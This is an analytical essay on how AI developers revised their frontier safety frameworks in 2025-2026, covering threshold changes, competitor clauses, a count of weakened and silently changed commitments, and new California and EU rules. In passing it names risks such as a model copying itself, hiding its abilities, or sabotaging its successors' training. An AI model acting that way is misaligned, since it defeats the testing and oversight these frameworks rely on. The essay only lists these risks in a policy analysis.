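xAI's lost number was a poor one to begin with. In December 2025 the company would deploy a model if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model states things that it has reason to think are false. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. In June 2026 xAI replaced this with acceptance criteria for each "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, "incorporating a margin of security" of no stated size. An outsider could have checked the old criterion and criticised it as absurdly loose. The new one might be stricter, but nobody outside xAI can tell.

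xAI published no explanation of this revision or any earlier one. In August 2025 it had also dropped a commitment that outsiders would red-team its safeguards. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether xAI had found a better method, lacked willing testers or wanted to save money.

A developer can also have a good reason to drop a numerical threshold. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. It said it wanted separate criteria for context, use case and impact instead of a single measure of performance. Safety engineers similarly emphasize the context of use, but the change still loosened the schedule because Naver no longer has to test at fixed intervals.

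OpenAI weakened the wording of its commitment to outside access. In 2023 it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version of its framework kept only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under the earlier text, a government institute that was refused access could say OpenAI had broken its promise.

Microsoft made a smaller change. It used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this aligned its schedule with regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a review at least every twelve months, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice. Reviewing the framework less often does not in itself permit a more dangerous model, but a company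 could weaken a more important commitment in the same way.

### What a developer does when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI also changed which dangers could trigger its safeguards. Its 2023 framework had four tracked categories. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion, which it would handle through other policies, and replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement, which focused the category more closely on AI research. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for research and added several narrower dangers to that list, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities. Only the three tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) had thresholds that required safeguards, so persuasion no longer had one.

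OpenAI added a footnote saying that a model made by shrinking or adjusting an existing one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original is below the high threshold. This is sensible for a copy that runs faster and does less. It is riskier for fine-tuning, because further training on a specialised subject could in principle give a model an ability that the original lacked.

In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," in the words of its changelog. Under its February 2025 framework, a model was high-risk if it would significantly help bring about a catastrophic outcome, and Meta stated that "we will not release the frontier AI externally." It replaced this with a promise not to deploy such a model externally "unless we have strong additional evidence" that safeguards would withstand attack and reduce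 the risk to moderate or lower.

The practical difference is smaller than those labels suggest. Under the first version, Meta also planned to bring the risk down to moderate, and could presumably have released the model after that. The new version at least specifies what evidence Meta would need. But the rule now includes a route to release, and Meta's own staff judge whether the evidence is strong enough. That judgement is particularly hard if Meta publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards with further training.

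Meta narrowed its framework in March 2025, when it replaced the published file without changing the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equaled the most capable one available, even if that one was dangerous.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was the most far-reaching. The company had described its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also committed to comparing a model still in training with one that already needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". As a last resort,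 the company would delete a model's weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed these commitments and kept two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic would delay such a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It would also delay if all competitors with such models had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

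The definition of "highly capable" includes a number and a baseline, unlike Google DeepMind's new threshold for AI research, but it is looser than what Anthropic had before. Version 2.2 required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the new policy has no threshold at that level. Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment.

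Anthropic also changed its security plans. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment regardless of what competitors do. But it made protection against theft by hostile states, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, one of its recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to promote these recommendations but said that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

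Anthropic moved some of the policy's commitments to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it first published in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. The old policy called for independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. In the compliance framework, Anthropic states that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. This wording is less specific, although a commitment in a legal compliance document may be easier to enforce. Readers now have to follow two documents, which change on different dates, to know what Anthropic has promised.

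### How competitor clauses can loosen one another

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or treat the risk from its own model as small, because a competitor has released a comparable model. In 2023 Anthropic rejected this reasoning except in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund trace how the company gradually accepted more of it. A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also urge the US government to act.

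OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025. Before relaxing a safeguard, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the competitor. In September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that marginal risk relative to competitors could inform its deployment decisions. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires more explanation than the other two policies. If Anthropic relies on such an argument, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to secure regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

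There is a reasonable case for these clauses. Suppose attackers can already download a model that enables ten successful attacks a year, and a second company then releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers gain no new capability, so there are still ten attacks. Strict safeguards on the second model would inconvenience its legitimate users without preventing any attacks.

However, if the first company now withdraws its model, the attackers will switch to the second and there will still be ten attacks. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, although the two models together enable every attack. If the second company had kept its safeguards, a regulator could have prevented all ten attacks by acting against the first company alone.

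The clauses can also affect one another. Imagine three developers that each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a newcomer whose comparable model blocks only 80%:

1. The first developer has a clause like OpenAI's. It must stay more protective than the newcomer, so it relaxes its safeguards to 85%.
2. The second considers marginal risk, as Google DeepMind does. Attackers now have two easier models to choose from, so it concludes that it would add little risk by moving to 85% too.
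3. The third has promised to match its competitors only if all of them have strong safeguards. That is no longer true, so it has to meet only whatever minimum it has set for itself.
4. The newcomer can now argue that its 80% is close to normal for the industry. If another company arrives with 60%, the process can begin again from a lower starting point.

No company has broken its own rules, but the first two now let through 15% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. The conditions in OpenAI's clause slow this process, because the company has to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the worst competitor and make its decision public. They don't set a minimum level of safeguards, whereas Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections does, at least for chemical and biological weapons.

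The sequence is hypothetical, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) saw the same danger in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warning that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. In nuclear power, by contrast, the risk a plant may pose to its neighbours does not depend on how safe other plants are. The paper assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. It recommended that developers define an explicit risk tolerance, partly because this gives outsiders a fixed point from which to see a standard loosen. Every developer scored below 25% on defining one.

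Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in companies' frameworks, and acknowledge that practice may differ. Anthropic's framework, before its February 2026 revision, had the highest overall score, at 34%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of workable methods cannot fully explain the low scores.

### Anthropic's case for promising less

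Anthropic explained its changes much more fully than most of its competitors did. Its main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so one company that pauses may achieve little if the others carry on. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

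Anthropic also wanted commitments it could keep, and described its new ones as "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Some of the old ones were probably not achievable. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who had developed the idea of if-then commitments and led the work on version 3.0, considers the highest RAND security level impossible at present. A company that promises something impossible will eventually have to stop work, break the promise or rewrite it.

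Another reason was that the old policy gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model was just below a threshold, since declaring that it had crossed one could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. A company may be more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are less severe. This incentive is a real weakness of if-then commitments, though a company could also address it by letting an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

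Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety efforts. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had explicitly reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

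One reader replied under the same post that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly concluded that the policy now rests on trust. Both are right that the policy isn't binding like a contract. But a promise that a company can revoke still has some force if revoking it is embarrassing, and the criticism Anthropic received in February suggests that it was embarrassing.

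Williams and Freund first had a rather negative view of the revision but came to see it more favourably. In their account, if Anthropic could not meet its own standards, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. The second option would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred the third because they valued honesty about constraints more than promises Anthropic would not keep. They were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

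They still saw two problems. If the difficulty is collective, Anthropic's reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might also copy the looser commitments without the new reporting. In the following months, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision tightened more commitments than it loosened, while xAI's June revision loosened more than it tightened. Neither revision shows that the company was responding to Anthropic.

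METR's policy director worried about gradual escalation. With a fixed threshold, the company has to act when a model crosses it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the risk rose by 10% from each quarterly report to the next, it would more than double after eight increases, or two years (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), although no report would contain an alarming jump.

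Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk as well as its own contribution to it, so readers can compare earlier and later reports. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main conclusions in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A risk could double and still be called "low", so even a rough range of probabilities would make the reports much easier to compare.

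### Where developers tightened their frameworks

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the clearest case of tightening. Zhu counted ten commitments that the company strengthened, six that it weakened and eleven that it added. Meta's second version strengthened thirteen, weakened eleven and added 57. The counts include any change to a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence, and give each change equal weight. A new duty to publish a document counts as much as a duty not to release a dangerous model, so the totals show the direction of a revision better than its effect on safety.

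When Anthropic loosened its commitments, it also tightened its disclosure rules. Its Risk Reports cover models that only its own staff use, if these pose significantly more risk than its public models. This closes a gap left by rules that apply only to release, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company can misuse one. Anthropic also added a sabotage threshold for models with enough access and independence to interfere with the training or testing of their successors.

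Anthropic decides what to redact from these reports. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, although Anthropic said it would work towards having them all reviewed. It has gone somewhat beyond that minimum. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of the February 2026 report, Anthropic provided unpublished evidence, including an internal review and some monitoring results. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei announced in September that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices.

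The reports seem to contain real information. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He made this judgement conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst. The same report lists further changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic had adjusted both within six months of publishing version 3.0.

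Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but says it will publicly grade its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. It compared the system with bounties on its biological safeguards that ran from April to September. This is useful evidence that such goals lead to safety work. But a company can meet every goal on its list and still find that its safeguards are inadequate for its next model, so these goals don't replace a promise to stop.

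### Amodei's defence in October 2026

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine criticisms of Anthropic. One, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that version 3.0 had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Another was that Anthropic had been the first to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei replied at length on 21 October and defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

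He argued more broadly that Anthropic should lead a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, which would raise the standard for everyone. He thought this worked far better if the company was at the frontier. On this view, falling behind is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, which explains why he would not want a rule that could force Anthropic to stop alone. The same reasoning lets the company regard almost any measure that keeps it competitive as good for safety, which is why outsiders want some of its limits in writing.

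Amodei offered Anthropic's conduct as evidence of its good faith. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners working on cyber defense. He estimated that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By that measure, Anthropic's lead had lasted about eight months, and the delay took up half of it.

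This was an expensive decision, and it suggests that Anthropic will hold back a model when it considers the danger serious. But the delay concerned cyberattacks, which Anthropic had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month that it first had these models. The policy gave readers no reason to expect the delay, and no grounds to object if Anthropic had released the models in March. Anthropic also had enough of a lead over its competitors to allow for a delay. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a less careful competitor close behind, which is the situation it gave as its reason for revising the policy.

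Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic chose to do this nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, but the announcement concerned general release, while the old commitment had also covered training.

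## September 2026: a count of how often commitments were weakened

There are examples of developers both loosening and tightening their frameworks, so Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced every commitment through twelve revisions and compared each change with what the developer had announced. Three-quarters of the commitments that changed became weaker. That figure leaves out everything the developers added, and it covers much more than thresholds.

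### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers. Nine are replacements that developers uploaded under an existing version number, and only Meta's changed a commitment. Five developers had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions. For most of the rest, Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

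For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier version and looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one. A commitment was anything the developer said it did or would do, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu coded each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survived only in another document or among the developer's recommendations. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened. The count produced 710 entries, of which about 540 were commitments from earlier versions and 170 were new.

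Rewording counted as a change only if it altered what the commitment required, of whom, when or how firmly. Zhu treated dropping an item from a list as a material change if the list began with "including" but not if it began with "for example", a rule that resembles one in legal drafting.

Applying these rules still requires judgement. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of AI progress only as an example, so under this rule its removal should not have counted as a weakening, yet Zhu uses it as a model case of a weakened threshold. Google DeepMind also removed the word "can" from the same sentence, which did narrow the threshold, so the change was probably coded correctly, though not for the reason given.

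### The silent revision rate

Zhu then asked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta stated in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release", so that change was announced. Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting its schedule for updates but did not mention that reviews would become half as frequent, so that change was partly announced. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to act promptly. Zhu found nothing in the company's account that identified this change, which made it silent.

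The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader of the account would miss. It has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which counts both the partly announced and the unmentioned changes, is 24 out of 42, or 57%, while the lenient rate counts only the unmentioned ones and is 24%.

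These are the results for all twelve revisions, with removed and relocated commitments counted as weakened:

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
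| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |
| All | 230 | 77 | 173 | 64% | 30% |

Someone who relied on the developers' accounts would have learned of about a third of the changes, seen hints of another third, and missed the rest.

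The overall rates exclude xAI because it publishes no account of its revisions to compare them with. As a result, the developer that explained its changes least does not raise the rates. If all 88 of xAI's changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer relaxes all three commitments in a security section but mentions only one of them in its announcement. Two of the three changes are silent if the coder counts each commitment, but the change counts as announced if the coder treats the section as one unit. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. These lower rates suit a reader who wants to know which parts of a framework have changed, while an auditor checking a particular promise is better served by the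 higher ones.

A long explanation doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to about 14,000 words, yet by the strict measure 58 of the 86 changes were silent. Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate, 48%, with an account of 358 words. Zhu found that developers who listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but this relationship almost disappears once the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Redlines work better. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries missed or blurred two of them. (A duty to list every change, which Zhu proposes, would make something like this compulsory.)

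It is too early to tell whether silence is becoming more common. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five after that. On a broader measure, developers also became less transparent about their general-purpose models in 2025, after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That measure covers what companies disclose about their models, not whether they keep or change their commitments.

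### What the 75% leaves out

Of the commitments that changed, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 and strengthened 77. This gives the 75% in Zhu's abstract. (The paper's text puts the total at 306, but the columns of its main table add up to 307. The difference comes from Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, which has 24 changed commitments in one table and 23 in another. The percentage is the same either way.)

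No single company explains the result. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, and it is 70% if the commitments that moved in both directions are left out. The share was similar before (78%) and after (72%) the start of 2026.

Including the 173 additions in the denominator makes a bigger difference, with weakenings then making up 230 of 480 changes, or 48%. But an addition is not always a tightening. For example, a new statement that a company "may" consult outside experts counts as an added commitment but requires nothing. A third of the additions come from Meta, which published a much longer document in 2026. Without Meta, the share of weakenings goes back up to 55%.

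A regulator who relies on an existing commitment needs to know what usually happens to commitments when a developer revises its framework. The better denominator for that purpose is all the commitments in the earlier versions, which excludes additions and includes commitments that did not change. Developers weakened about 43% of these commitments, strengthened 14% and left 43% unchanged, so an existing commitment was about three times as likely to be weakened as strengthened. Counting commitments can't show whether the frameworks as a whole became stricter or looser, because somebody would have to judge how much the additions were worth.

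Only 69 of the 480 changes concern thresholds, meaning the results that count as crossing one or the events that trigger a test. Another 86 concern governance, and the rest cover areas such as testing methods, security and disclosure. Zhu reports how many of the 69 were silent (60% by the strict measure, among those with an account) but not how many weakened a commitment. The 75% therefore covers safety commitments in general, and the share for thresholds alone could be higher or lower.

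Even a count restricted to thresholds would not measure how much risk they permit. Anthropic loosened its policy by removing cyber operations, but soon afterwards it still delayed its Mythos-class models over the danger of cyberattacks. Conversely, a framework whose wording never changes will permit more harm if more people try to misuse the models.

Zhu also had no other industry to compare these companies with. The history of nuclear safety suggests that some loosening is normal when an institution revises its own rules. The principles that the NRC dropped from its safety goals would count as removals under Zhu's codes, even though the goals were still in draft.

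### Are weakenings announced less often?

By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which described how specialists who each see only their own part of an organisation can miss the sum of many small deviations. This could explain incomplete changelogs, but not why weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. The second is that organisations present a formal structure to outsiders but behave differently in practice, which would lead them to publicise what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, but does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything.

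The evidence for a difference is rather thin. By the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from partial announcements, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers seem to have mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but to have been vaguer about the direction of the change when they weakened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Such vagueness is still a fault, because a reader who hears that a threshold has been sharpened is unlikely to expect it to be looser.

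The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats all 241 changes as independent even though changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Zhu raises this objection to the same test when comparing kinds of announcement, but relies on the test here. A cruder check is to look at each revision separately. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that had an account. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, at least seven of the eight revisions would lean the same way about 7% of the time. Some of these comparisons also rest on very few cases, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments.

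### Language models as coders

Zhu was the only person who coded the data, working with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model made the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. The same model then coded the data three more times. At least one of these runs disagreed with the existing codes on 249 entries. Zhu re-examined those entries, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements by hand.

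Recoding lowered the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The distinctions between these categories were subtle. For example, Anthropic announced that it was giving up a whole class of commitments without naming its promise to delete model weights, and Zhu first coded the change to that promise as partly announced and later as announced.

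Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Both models scored 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change. Nearly all the disagreements about announcement were between "announced" and "partly announced", and the finding that developers are quieter about weakening commitments depends on that distinction.

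All the models came from Anthropic, whose documents supplied about a third of the material changes. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured Anthropic, since they rated 88% of the changed commitments in its two revisions as weakened, a higher share than for any other developer except OpenAI. But related models may misread a passage in the same way, and agreement between them would not reveal the error. Zhu has published the coding instructions and the sample so that others can repeat the count.

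### How much the frameworks contained to begin with

A count of changes does not show whether a framework was any good before the developer changed it. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the same twelve developers against their 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it deals with it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, and these are the scores in the version of March 2026:

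| Developer | Analysing and evaluating risks | Governance | Identifying risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 49% | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 35% | 32% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 38% | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 15% | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 11% | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 24% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 22% | 11% | 23% | 18% |
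| xAI | 21% | 16% | 22% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 10% | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 28% | 75% | 47% | 54% | 51% |

The last row shows how far a developer could get by copying its competitors. In governance it could reach 75%, because somebody has already written down most of the necessary practices. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its risk committee, while ten of the other eleven scored nothing. (The non-profit SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did this work, had helped G42 write its framework.)

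By contrast, a developer that took the best available answer to every question in risk analysis and evaluation, the group that covers tolerances and thresholds, would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. That is a reasonable excuse for lacking good risk estimates, but a weaker one for not stating a tolerance, which a company can simply choose. On this point the scores support Khlaaf and West.

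The scores measure whether a framework describes a practice, and are a poor guide to whether the practice is strict. A developer could score well by defining a capability threshold very clearly, even if it set the threshold far too high. Anthropic's scores are also based on its policy before the February 2026 revision.

Two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost marks on several criteria. Google DeepMind lost them for vaguer thresholds and xAI for weaker promises about outside testing. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. A count cannot capture this sequence, and Zhu's totals for the same revision, 17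 weakenings and ten strengthenings, look no worse than those for most other companies.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

One index does try to follow companies over time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies about every six months. For safety frameworks the panel uses SaferAI's list of indicators but gives its own grades. The table compares the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, with the main revision that each company made in between:

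| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No revision | No revision | No revision |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | D+ | D | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Apart from Meta's, the grades that changed moved in the opposite direction to the count. Anthropic's rose after the revision with the most weakenings in Zhu's data, while Google DeepMind and xAI went down after strengthening more commitments than they weakened. (xAI's much looser revision of 30 June came too late for the panel to consider.)

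One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But the panel grades the whole framework as it stands, so a company can give up its most important promise and still be graded above its competitors. The panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and counted the outside reviews of its risk reports in its favour.

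The grades are also too coarse to be strong evidence. Each is an average of a few reviewers' opinions, each reviewer decides which indicators matter most, and the panel lost two members and gained one between the editions. A one-step change, such as Anthropic's, may only reflect the change in reviewers.

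## July 2025 to December 2026: California and the European Union give the frameworks legal force

When developers revised their frontier safety frameworks, they weakened about three times as many existing commitments as they strengthened. Until 2026 these commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke one risked little more than criticism. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. In August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce EU rules that developers can meet partly by writing a framework. A New York law similar to California's takes effect in January 2027.

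All three let developers choose their own capability thresholds. This could entrench loose thresholds if officials come to treat a company's limit as the legal limit and find it hard to ask for a stricter one. It could also make developers keep promises they would otherwise drop.

### What the three laws require

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
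| Who chooses the threshold | The developer, which must justify it to the EU's AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Who may change it | The developer, which must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" | The developer | The developer |
| What it must disclose about a change | A changelog on how and why, and the full text to the AI Office within five business days | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days | The same as in California |
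| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A company with $10 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $300 million in the European Union and up to $1 million per violation in California.

These laws concern the danger from commercial models, and none of them deals with the reliability of military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and both American laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

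### Acceptable risk in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers that come with the highest capabilities. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must comply with the Act in some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore still object in principle to a signatory's threshold.

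The full text is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. It may develop or release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must strengthen its protections, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

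The Code therefore requires a threshold but doesn't specify one. It goes further than the first frameworks by requiring an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is. But the estimate can be in words, and one of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". One company could use "unlikely" for a chance of one in ten and another for one in ten thousand.

Signatories have less freedom over which dangers they cover. The Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers and set capability tiers for each: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its main framework in April 2025, and Anthropic removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A signatory that drops one of the four dangers from its own policy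 must still give the AI Office a threshold for it, so the Code limits how far a developer can loosen its policy in this respect.

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for harm to happen, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, and no other known difference materially increases the risk. The signatory then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

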